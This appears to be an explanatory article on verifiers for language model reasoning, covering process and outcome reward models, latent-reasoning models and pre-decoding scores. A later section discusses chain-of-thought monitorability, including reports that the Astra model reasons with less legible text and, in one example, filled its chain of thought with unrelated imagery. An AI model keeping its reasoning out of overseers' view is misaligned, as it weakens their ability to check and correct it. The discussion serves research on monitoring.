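# Scoring reasoning strategies before decoding, compared with process reward models

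## What is scored, and when

A verifier is a trained model that estimates whether a language model's solution is correct, or whether an attempt still in progress will be correct. A language model that fails a problem on one try will often solve it on another, so anyone who samples several attempts needs a way to choose among them. The established tool for multi-step problems is the process reward model (PRM), a verifier that scores each written step of a solution. More recent work scores an attempt from the model's internal vectors, and some of it does so before the model writes any of its solution.

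### Tokens, candidates and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. To extend the text, the model uses the final layer's hidden state at the latest position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, and the model adds it to the input and repeats the process. This conversion of hidden states into output tokens is called decoding, and it loses information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, but the output keeps only the chosen word. A pre-decoding score is one that a verifier computes before the model produces any token of the candidate's solution.

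Because the pick is usually random, the same question gives different solutions on different runs. The simplest way to use them is majority voting, which samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer, without a verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for written reasoning. The intuition, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that different sound arguments tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

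Best-of-N sampling produces N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this with a verifier that judged finished solutions to problems from GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Training such a verifier involves sampling many solutions to each training problem and labeling each one correct or incorrect, as *V-STaR* (2024) describes.

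Suppose five attempts at (3 × 2) + 1 give 9, 7, 9, 7 and 9, because three of them added 2 and 1 first. Majority voting returns 9. Best-of-N returns 7 if the verifier gives its top score to one of the two correct attempts. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct, so it counts this problem as solved whichever method is used. It is therefore the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that chooses among the candidates.

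Sampling many candidates can produce correct answers to far more problems than a single try. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), one model fixed 15.9% of the software issues in a benchmark with one sample per issue and 56% with 250. Automatic checks can identify the working fixes in this benchmark. On tasks without such checks, the gains from majority voting and reward models levelled off after several hundred samples, because these methods failed to select correct candidates that the model had generated.

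The usual measure of how well a verifier ranks candidates is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the two correct attempts above score 0.8 and 0.4, and the three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether candidates that score 0.8 succeed 80% of the time.

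Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) sort verifiers into outcome-level and process-level in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished solution. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), it computes p = ORM(q, x), the probability that solution x to question q ends in the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) computes a separate p_t for each step x_t, given the question and the steps before it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), verifiers trained on step labels were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than verifiers trained on outcome labels.

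### Two models that reason in vectors

A latent reasoning model carries out intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written tokens. Its latent trajectory is the sequence of vectors it passes through before or while it answers. Two designs recur in work on verifiers, and the difference between them determines when a score can be available.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, which makes one change to an ordinary model by adding a latent mode. A special marker after the question starts this mode. The model then feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input vector, instead of decoding a word and feeding in that word's vector. Hao and colleagues call each of these vectors a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker ends the latent mode, and the model writes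 its answer in the ordinary way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes this layout as a prompt, then K latent positions, then the answer.

The model needs staged training to use those positions. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with latent thoughts in stages, two thoughts per step, until six thoughts replaced all the written reasoning on GSM8K. Coconut then answered 34.1% of the test problems correctly, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer without reasoning and 42.9% for one that wrote out its reasoning. Without the staged training, Coconut scored 14.4%, so the latent positions alone did not improve accuracy.

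Huginn-3.5B is a different kind of machine. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it from scratch in three parts. An input block of two layers turns the text so far into vectors e. A recurrent block R of four layers then runs repeatedly, starting from random noise s₀ and computing

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

with the same e supplied afresh on every pass. An output block of two layers converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. The default is 32 passes, which makes eight physical layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The repetition matters a great deal: on GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 34.8% under strict answer matching with 32 passes and zero with one.

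After producing each token, Huginn restarts its loop from new noise. Coconut therefore has one latent trajectory per answer, while Huginn has one per token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms of sequence length, which Coconut increases by adding positions and recurrence in depth leaves unchanged.

The designs also differ in how they produce multiple candidates. Coconut's latent mode has no random sampling, so the same question always leads to the same thoughts. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces variation by adding noise to the thoughts or by randomly disabling parts of the network. Huginn starts from random noise, but Geiping and colleagues found that different starting noise leads to similar trajectories, which helps stability but limits variety.

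In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) tested Huginn with 32 passes on 1,000 problems from SVAMP, a set of grade-school word problems. Its sampled answers were all wrong for 454 problems, all right for 486 and mixed for 60. Coverage was therefore 54.6%, and even a perfect verifier could have changed the outcome on only the 60 mixed problems.

Researchers disagree about whether these vectors amount to reasoning. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut's first thought, when decoded, often corresponds to an intermediate value in the calculation. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing the thoughts had little effect on the model's behaviour, and concluded that they are mostly placeholders. For Huginn, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of a structured chain of reasoning in the loop, though it did not rule one out. Hao and colleagues' controls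 gave mixed results. When they replaced the thoughts with contentless pause tokens but kept the staged training, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 24.1% on GSM8K, but only from 97.0% to 96.6% on ProsQA, a logic task.

A verifier can work while this dispute is unresolved, because it only needs vectors that correlate with success. But the dispute does make it hard to justify calling a latent step "correct", because nobody can yet say what claim such a step encodes.

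### One sum at four moments

In the (3 × 2) + 1 example, a verifier can first give a score when the model has read the question but produced nothing. The verifier could use the words of the question, or the hidden state at the question's last token, to predict whether an attempt will succeed. That may help in deciding how many attempts to make, but not in choosing among them, because all the attempts share the question and so get the same score. The exception is a system that fixes a strategy for each candidate in advance, since the candidates then differ before any text exists.

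AUROC can hide this limitation. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in nine attempts out of ten and a hard one right in one out of ten. A verifier scores every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Over all twenty attempts, the AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Best-of-N depends on the within-question AUROC, which can't be determined from a single AUROC over a whole test set.

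The second time to score is after the model has produced a latent trajectory but before it gives an answer. Du and colleagues ran Huginn's loop on this same sum for 64 passes, twice the default, and decoded the state at intervals to see which tokens ranked highest.

| Passes completed | Five top-ranked tokens for (3 × 2) + 1 | Five top-ranked tokens for (8 − 2) + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −, 1, 3, 2, 4 | −, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
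| 32 | 6, 1, 5, 7, 4 | 6, 4, 1, −, 5 |
| 48 | 6, 1, 7, 5, 9 | 6, 4, −, 5, 8 |
| 64 | 7, 1, 6, 5, 9 | 6, 4, 8, −, 1 |

For the first sum, the intermediate product, 6, leads at pass 32, and the correct answer overtakes it by pass 64. For the second, the model stays on 6 and never reaches 8. A verifier at this point has to tell such trajectories apart, though at pass 32 both have the same top-ranked token. It can use the full vectors, which hold much more information than five tokens. Du and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how often the two cases can be separated.

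At the third moment, the model has written part of a solution, say "3 × 2 = 6", and a PRM scores that part. The candidate now contains a step that a reader can check, and if the score is low, the system can abandon the attempt before generating the rest.

The fourth moment is after the whole solution, when the text ends in "6 + 1 = 7" or a wrong answer. An ORM scores at this point, where it has the most evidence but saves the least compute, because the system has already decoded every candidate in full.

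Scoring before decoding does not always save much computation. On GSM8K, Coconut uses about eight positions per problem, six of which are thoughts. A verifier that runs after all six thoughts can save only about two positions of computation.

### Three questions to ask of a verifier

Three things about a verifier can vary independently: what it reads, when it scores and what it predicts.

The scorer takes either text or vectors as input. You et al. argue that existing PRMs cannot score latent thoughts because these have no linguistic form. Their verifier, LatentRM, therefore takes the question and the latent thoughts so far, and outputs a score for each thought.

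When it scores is either before or after decoding, and the four moments refine that division.

A PRM predicts either that a step is right or that the attempt will succeed, and these can differ. In the sum, a candidate that opens with "2 + 1 = 3" has written a true statement but is probably on its way to the wrong answer, 9. One that opens with "3 × 2 = 5" has made an error but may notice it and still reach the correct answer, 7. Which one a PRM predicts depends on how its makers labelled the training steps. LatentRM predicts success, because its training labels come from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a given thought to see how many reach the right answer.

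| Verifier | Reads | Scores | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that uses the question alone | text or vectors | before decoding | the attempt will succeed |
| LatentRM, from You and colleagues | vectors | before the answer is decoded | the attempt will succeed |
| Process reward model | text | after each written step | the step is right, or the attempt will succeed |
| Outcome reward model, as in Cobbe and colleagues | text | after the whole solution | the final answer is right |
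| Latent classifier, from Du and colleagues | vectors | after the output is decoded | the final answer is right |

The table lists "latent" in the second column and "before decoding" in the third because a method can have one property without the other. For example, a predictor that reads the words of the question can score before decoding, but it is not latent. The classifier of Du and colleagues is latent but does not score before decoding. This is easy to miss because their paper describes the model as first forming a latent trajectory and then generating the answer from its last state.

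The classifier's input determines when it can score an answer. For each pass of the loop, that input holds one vector for every token of the output, and the classifier averages over all of them. Geiping and colleagues built Huginn to run a new loop for each token, with the earlier tokens as input, so the vectors for the tenth token of an answer cannot exist until the model has decoded the first nine. Du and colleagues do not say this, but their definitions are hard to read any other way. The whole trajectory comes before the text only when the answer is a single token, as in the sums above.

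## What a process reward model's step score means

When a process reward model (PRM) scores a written step at 0.9, the number can mean that the step is probably correct or that the attempt will probably succeed. The two estimates are usually correlated, because sound steps tend to lead to right answers, but they can differ widely in a single solution.

### A sound step and a promising one

Suppose a model is asked for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ and starts multiplying: 7² = 49, 7³ = 343, 7⁴ = 2,401, 7⁵ = 16,807. Every line is correct, but 7¹⁰⁰ has 85 digits, and a model that keeps multiplying will probably make a mistake before it finishes. The score for the last line should be close to 1 if it measures whether the step is correct, but much lower if it predicts whether the attempt will succeed, unless the model is likely to notice a shortcut.

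In another attempt, the model writes 7³ = 347, corrects this to 343 on the next line, finds that the last digits repeat in a cycle of four (7, 9, 3, 1), and answers 1 because 100 is a multiple of 4. The attempt succeeds even though the line with 347 is wrong. Some errors don't need correcting, because a model that writes 7³ = 353 still has the right last digit and can still reach the right answer.

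Whether a step is correct depends only on the step and what comes before it, but the chance of success also depends on the model that writes the rest. A strong model may recover from 347 nine times in ten and a weak one hardly ever, so the correct forecast for the same line is different for each model. A PRM that forecasts success therefore does so for the model that wrote its training completions, and its scores may be inaccurate when someone pairs it with a different one.

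### Labels from people and labels from rollouts

A PRM's training labels determine which event it predicts. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the 2023 study that made PRMs prominent, people read model-written solutions to mathematics problems and marked each step up to the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 712,000 step labels across 98,000 problem-solution pairs, according to *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). These labels indicate whether each step is correct, and producing them took a great deal of human reading.

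*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with sampling. From each step, a model writes several rollouts, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. The soft label is the share that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any succeed and 0 otherwise. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Nobody judges the step itself, so both labels measure the rollouts' success, even if the training set calls them "correct" and "incorrect".

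Hard labels can mark wrong steps as correct. If a model recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, and the step is labeled correct, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Valid steps can also be mislabeled. If a valid step has a difficult stretch ahead and only 5% of rollouts from it succeed, it is labeled incorrect 66% of the time. Adding rollouts makes this second error less common but the first more common. It also takes more compute, and eight rollouts from each of four steps already require 32 extra completions for one training solution.

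### From labels to a score for the whole solution

Most PRMs are what Khalifa and colleagues call discriminative. The verifier, itself a language model, reads the problem and the solution so far, and an added classification layer converts its hidden states for each step into a number p_t between 0 and 1. The verifier computes these hidden states from the text and has no access to those of the model that wrote the solution.

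Training usually minimises binary cross-entropy. For a solution with T labelled steps, where y_t is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

Suppose a theatre has 8 rows of 12 seats, a quarter of the seats are empty, and each occupied seat cost £5. A model works out the takings in four steps:

1. 8 × 12 = 96 seats
2. 96 ÷ 4 = 24 empty seats
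3. 96 − 24 = 62 occupied seats
4. 62 × 5 = £310

Step 3 should give 72, and the right answer is £360. An annotator who stops at the first error labels the steps 1, 1 and 0. If the PRM scores them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, their terms in the loss are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.51, with an average of 0.22. If the PRM had scored step 3 at 0.90, that step's term would have been 2.30, so training corrects the PRM most strongly when it is confidently wrong.

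Step 4 is hard to label because its multiplication is right but starts from a wrong number. An annotator who judged the step on its own would accept it, but nearly every rollout from it would fail. This is one reason to stop labelling at the first error.

Best-of-N requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. The table compares the flawed solution with a correct one that gets somewhat low PRM scores at every step, perhaps because of unusual wording.

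| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, £310 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Correct, £360 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Only the minimum picks the correct solution here. It scores a solution by its weakest step, which suits mathematics, but one mistakenly low step score can make a good solution rank too low. The product penalises length. Four steps at 0.9 give 0.66 and eight give 0.43, even though every step has the same score. The mean, by contrast, can hide an error in a long solution. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average about 0.91.

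How step scores are combined should depend on what they mean. If p_t is the probability that step t is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If p_t is the probability that the attempt will succeed, it already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. For example, if the forecast is 0.5 at each of four steps, the product is about 0.06, even though the estimated chance of success is still 0.5. The natural summary of such forecasts is the last score, because it is based on the most text. Both interpretations assume calibrated scores, which cross-entropy training encourages but does not guarantee.

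Verifier scores can also be used to weight a majority vote. In most of their best-of-N experiments, Khalifa and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Two solutions ending in £360 with scores of 0.40 and 0.35, a total of 0.75, would beat one ending in £310 with a score of 0.60.

### Finding the first error

A PRM can be good at one prediction and poor at the other, so the two need separate tests. *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tests predictions of correctness. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and the verifier has to identify the same step or report no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound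 ones. A verifier that finds the right step in 40% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 55, while one that accepts every solution scores 0 because its accuracy on flawed solutions is zero.

Zheng and colleagues found that most PRMs of 2024 failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models that were only prompted to critique the solution step by step. A PRM they trained on PRM800K's human labels did better than the existing PRMs.

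*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the Alibaba Qwen team that had built the benchmark, found that rollout labels generally produced worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. This is because, as the arithmetic above suggests, rollouts measure what the completing model can do from a step, which is an unreliable guide to whether the step is right. To address this, the team kept only the training solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed about where the error was.

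The same study criticised best-of-N as a test of PRMs. Models often reach the right answer through a flawed derivation, and best-of-N counts choosing such a solution as a success. A PRM that tolerates bad steps can therefore score higher on best-of-N than one that penalises them. The study also found that many PRMs tended to give their lowest score to the final step, which states the answer. Under the minimum rule, such a PRM works largely as an outcome reward model (ORM).

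If someone only wants right answers, best-of-N measures what they care about, and a tolerant PRM is fine. But a high best-of-N score is misleading when it is used as evidence that the PRM can find errors.

### A grader that reasons before it judges

A discriminative PRM does a fixed amount of computation per step, however hard the step is to check. A generative PRM instead writes an analysis of each step and ends with a verdict. The probability it assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the step score.

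Khalifa and colleagues tested several open models and found that prompting an ordinary reasoning model to do this works badly. Changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by three or four points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others got stuck in loops until they ran out of tokens. Most accurate verifications ended within 3,000 tokens, while the lengths of inaccurate ones peaked sharply between 7,000 and 8,000.

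Their verifier, ThinkPRM, fixes most of this with a little training. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote examinations of solutions from PRM800K. Khalifa and colleagues kept an examination only if it had the right format, stayed within a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 examinations, covering about 8,000 step labels, and trained four models on them. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

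In one sample, ThinkPRM checks a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from a corner. It recomputes the original surface area as 40 and accepts the first step. The solution then claims that the cut removes three faces and adds three. ThinkPRM rechecks this claim by considering the corner, then accepts the step. A reader can follow this reasoning and say exactly where they disagree, which a score of 0.9 alone does not allow.

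On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the training raised F1 for every model, by more than 70 points for the smallest. ThinkPRM also beat discriminative PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels, by up to 8 points. It beat them in best-of-N on MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school competition, too. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it beat verifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a subset of GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and by 4.5% on a subset of LiveCodeBench (programming). The ProcessBench result is more reliable than the best-of-N results, which used only 100 problems from MATH-500 and fewer from AIME.

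The 8,000 labels only filter examinations that a capable reasoning model has already written, so most of ThinkPRM's skill comes from the models behind it. ThinkPRM saves human labelling work but uses more compute each time it runs. Each verification takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while the theatre solution above takes fewer than a hundred. For short solutions, checking the candidates with ThinkPRM can take far more compute than generating them.

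### Step scores that multiply to an outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to connect the two meanings with probability theory. Their conditional reward model (CRM), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, estimates for each step the probability h(t) that the attempt goes wrong at step t, given that it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means entering a state from which this attempt will not reach the right answer. The probability of having survived up to step t is then

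S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

At the last step, T, S(T) is the probability that the final answer is right, and it serves as the score for best-of-N.

If the scores for the flawed theatre solution were CRM scores, h would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10. The product in the table, 0.31, would be the estimated chance that £310 is right. The same scores also give the chance that the solution first went wrong at each step: 5% for step 1, 9.5% for step 2, 51% for step 3 and 3% for step 4. Apart from rounding, these four chances and the 31% chance that the answer is right add up to 100%.

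The training loss is −log S(T) for a solution with the right answer. For a solution with a wrong answer, it is −log(1 − S(T)) plus −log of the probability that the first wrong step is the labelled one. CRM differs less from ordinary PRMs than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they contrast it with PRMs that judge each step in isolation. An ordinary PRM also reads the earlier steps. Apart from averaging, −log S(T) is the cross-entropy of a solution whose steps are all labelled correct, and the term for the first wrong step is the cross-entropy of a solution labelled up to its first error. CRM adds the term −log(1 − S(T)), which penalises a high overall score for a solution that failed, and a principled reason to use the product.

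Zhang and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same data and base models. With verifiers built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the percentages of MATH500 problems solved were:

| Method | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 46.2 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| ORM | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| CRM | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Coverage | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

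Step scores clearly help here, and CRM adds up to two points over an ordinary PRM at the larger sample sizes. However, CRM had the highest accuracy in only 11 of 20 comparisons across two datasets, two base models and five values of N. With 128 candidates (bottom row), it closed only about a quarter of the gap between majority voting and the 90.2% ceiling.

CRM did better at guiding unfinished attempts. In beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions and drops the others, it came first in 22 of 24 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples on MATH500, it reached 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative.

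Zhang and colleagues also claim that CRM scores are comparable across questions, because S(t) is defined the same way for every question. To test this, they pooled the responses to all questions and measured how well the scores ranked correct ones above incorrect ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. CRM scored 0.850 on GSM-Plus and 0.801 on MATH500, compared with 0.845 and 0.781 for the ordinary PRM. The gains are small, and a pooled measure can't show how well the scores separate candidates for the same question.

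Until the final step, S(t) is the probability that nothing has gone wrong yet, not the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. Every factor is at most 1, so S(t) can only fall or stay level as the solution grows, whereas a forecast of success should rise when the model gets past the hard part. S(t) is therefore useful for comparing attempts of similar length but too optimistic as a forecast. The training labels came from Math-Shepherd, so CRM's estimates of the first wrong step share the weaknesses of rollouts.

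### The value of a step that people can read

The main advantage of a PRM over other verifiers is that its step scores show where the error is. An ORM can give the whole theatre solution 0.2, but the PRM gives its low score to "96 − 24 = 62", a line anyone can check. A system can then cut the attempt back to step 2 and try again from there. A developer can also collect the lines that the PRM rejects and see whether the rejections make sense, whereas a latent thought has no such lines to check.

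All this assumes that the written steps produce the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, put that assumption to the test. They cut a model's written reasoning short after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared p_k, the probability of its eventual answer after k tokens, with p_T, the probability after all the reasoning. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, averages the difference over all cuts:

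CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the answer is as likely after three tokens of reasoning as after three hundred, CIR is near zero, meaning the reasoning made no difference. A companion measure, sufficiency of reasoning, is whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

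They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the operations. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first, which is good evidence that the reasoning contributed little to performance.

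On such a task, a PRM can still find a real mistake in step 3. The mistake may even predict a wrong answer, since whatever makes the model fail may also cause errors in its written reasoning. But step 3 did not cause the answer, so correcting it and continuing would probably not change the result. The step score can therefore still help predict whether the answer will be right, but it doesn't identify why the answer is wrong.

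The result is limited because the models were small and had no earlier training in extended reasoning, and many of the tasks turned out to be solvable without it. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably increased. In a geometry task, for example, the model wrote out slopes, line equations and an intersection, and used them. Hard mathematics, where people mostly use PRMs, is probably more like these tasks.

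Training can also make the text matter more. Yu and colleagues raised both measures by first training on a few high-quality written solutions, or by rewarding the measures directly. Accuracy was no lower than when they rewarded the answer alone. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They found that this made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand.

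### Models that need to write less

The structure of a standard language model gives a reason to expect hard problems to leave a written trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long serial reasoning in such a model has to pass through the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces output. For a longer calculation, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back. This argument supports PRMs only on problems above a certain difficulty, and that threshold rises with the amount of work a model can do per token. A recurrent design like Huginn's is meant to raise it.

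In September 2026, it looked as if a leading commercial model had taken a step in this direction. The claim came from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the report to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source called the technique "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer.

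OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on social media. Hashim notes that he did not deny the use of recurrence, but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. That is compatible with a loop that runs a few times, and would rule out anything like unlimited silent reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn cites were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent for other companies. Whether Astra used recurrence was still unsettled three months later, on 5 December, when *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) described it as only "reportedly"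 a looped transformer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged at the launch on 3 September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can do a much larger range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on competition mathematics and found that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve problems that take humans 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had been in its training data.

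It is unclear how much of this comes from recurrence. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain a related change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, but that does not settle what caused the gain in unwritten reasoning. In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They found that lower perplexity also improves it, meaning that the model predicts the next token better before its later training. Since every developer wants lower perplexity, models will probably need less text for a given problem even if no other developer adopts recurrence.

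The immediate effect is that a PRM has less text to grade. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. When the chain is empty, the PRM can score only the final answer, so it becomes an ORM. Any text that remains can also be unrelated to the problem. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to reason about the question. It filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and answered correctly. This is an easy case because the question needs recall more than derivation. Still, a PRM could not have found a false step in that text or a step that led to the answer.

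## What a reasoning strategy is before it is written

A score computed before decoding can rank attempts at the same question only if the attempts already differ, and the method each will follow is the natural candidate for that difference. For example, a model asked for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ can multiply out the powers or look for a cycle in the last digits, and this choice largely determines its chance of success before it writes anything.

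### Choosing a strategy and writing it out

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, split a model's behaviour into these two stages. With x for the question, y for the written solution and z for the strategy,

p(y|x) = Σ_z r(z|x) g(y|x,z)

The router r gives the probability of each strategy for this question, and the generator g writes a solution using the chosen strategy. An ordinary model has no variable z that anyone can set, so the formula only describes such a model.

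Given this factorisation, a pre-decoding verifier should estimate

V(x,z) = Σ_y g(y|x,z) c(x,y)

where c(x,y) is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. V(x,z) is the chance that a solution written under strategy z is correct. Suppose a model multiplies out the powers of 7 in 70% of its attempts and succeeds in 10% of those, while it looks for a cycle in the other 30% and succeeds in 90% of those. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. Anyone who knew V would have it look for the cycle every time and get 90%.

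Here the model more often uses the method that works less well for it, so r is a poor guide to V. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem in practice. How often a strategy appears in solutions does not reliably predict whether suggesting it to a model helps. Resemblance to the problem is not enough either, so the paper's method selects up to five strategies per problem based on signs that the model can carry them out. People may do something similar. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a 2017 proposal by Lieder and Griffiths that people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform on problems with particular features, and weigh that against the time and effort it takes.

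Rollouts sampled under a fixed z give an estimate of V. One in ten attempts that look for the cycle still fails, and because V is an average, it does not identify which one.

### How far ahead an ordinary model commits itself

In an ordinary model, all attempts share the same hidden state at the end of the question, so that state can encode the probability r(z|x) of each strategy z but not which strategy a particular attempt will use. The attempts diverge only afterwards, when randomly sampled tokens lead one to multiply and another to use the cycle.

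Once the first tokens exist, the states differ, and the question is how far ahead those states commit the model. Most of the evidence comes from grammar and rhyme, where researchers can identify the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if an internal representation causes a later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits (backward planning).

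One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the internal features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. This is planning only one word ahead. For rhyming couplets, they pushed the models towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

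In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal. When they steered Gemma2 9B towards rhymes in "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the second line again. In every model, lines written without steering led back to their own rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines did about as well. Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly over standards of evidence, because a line can favour its rhyme more than chance would without being better suited to it than the line it replaced.

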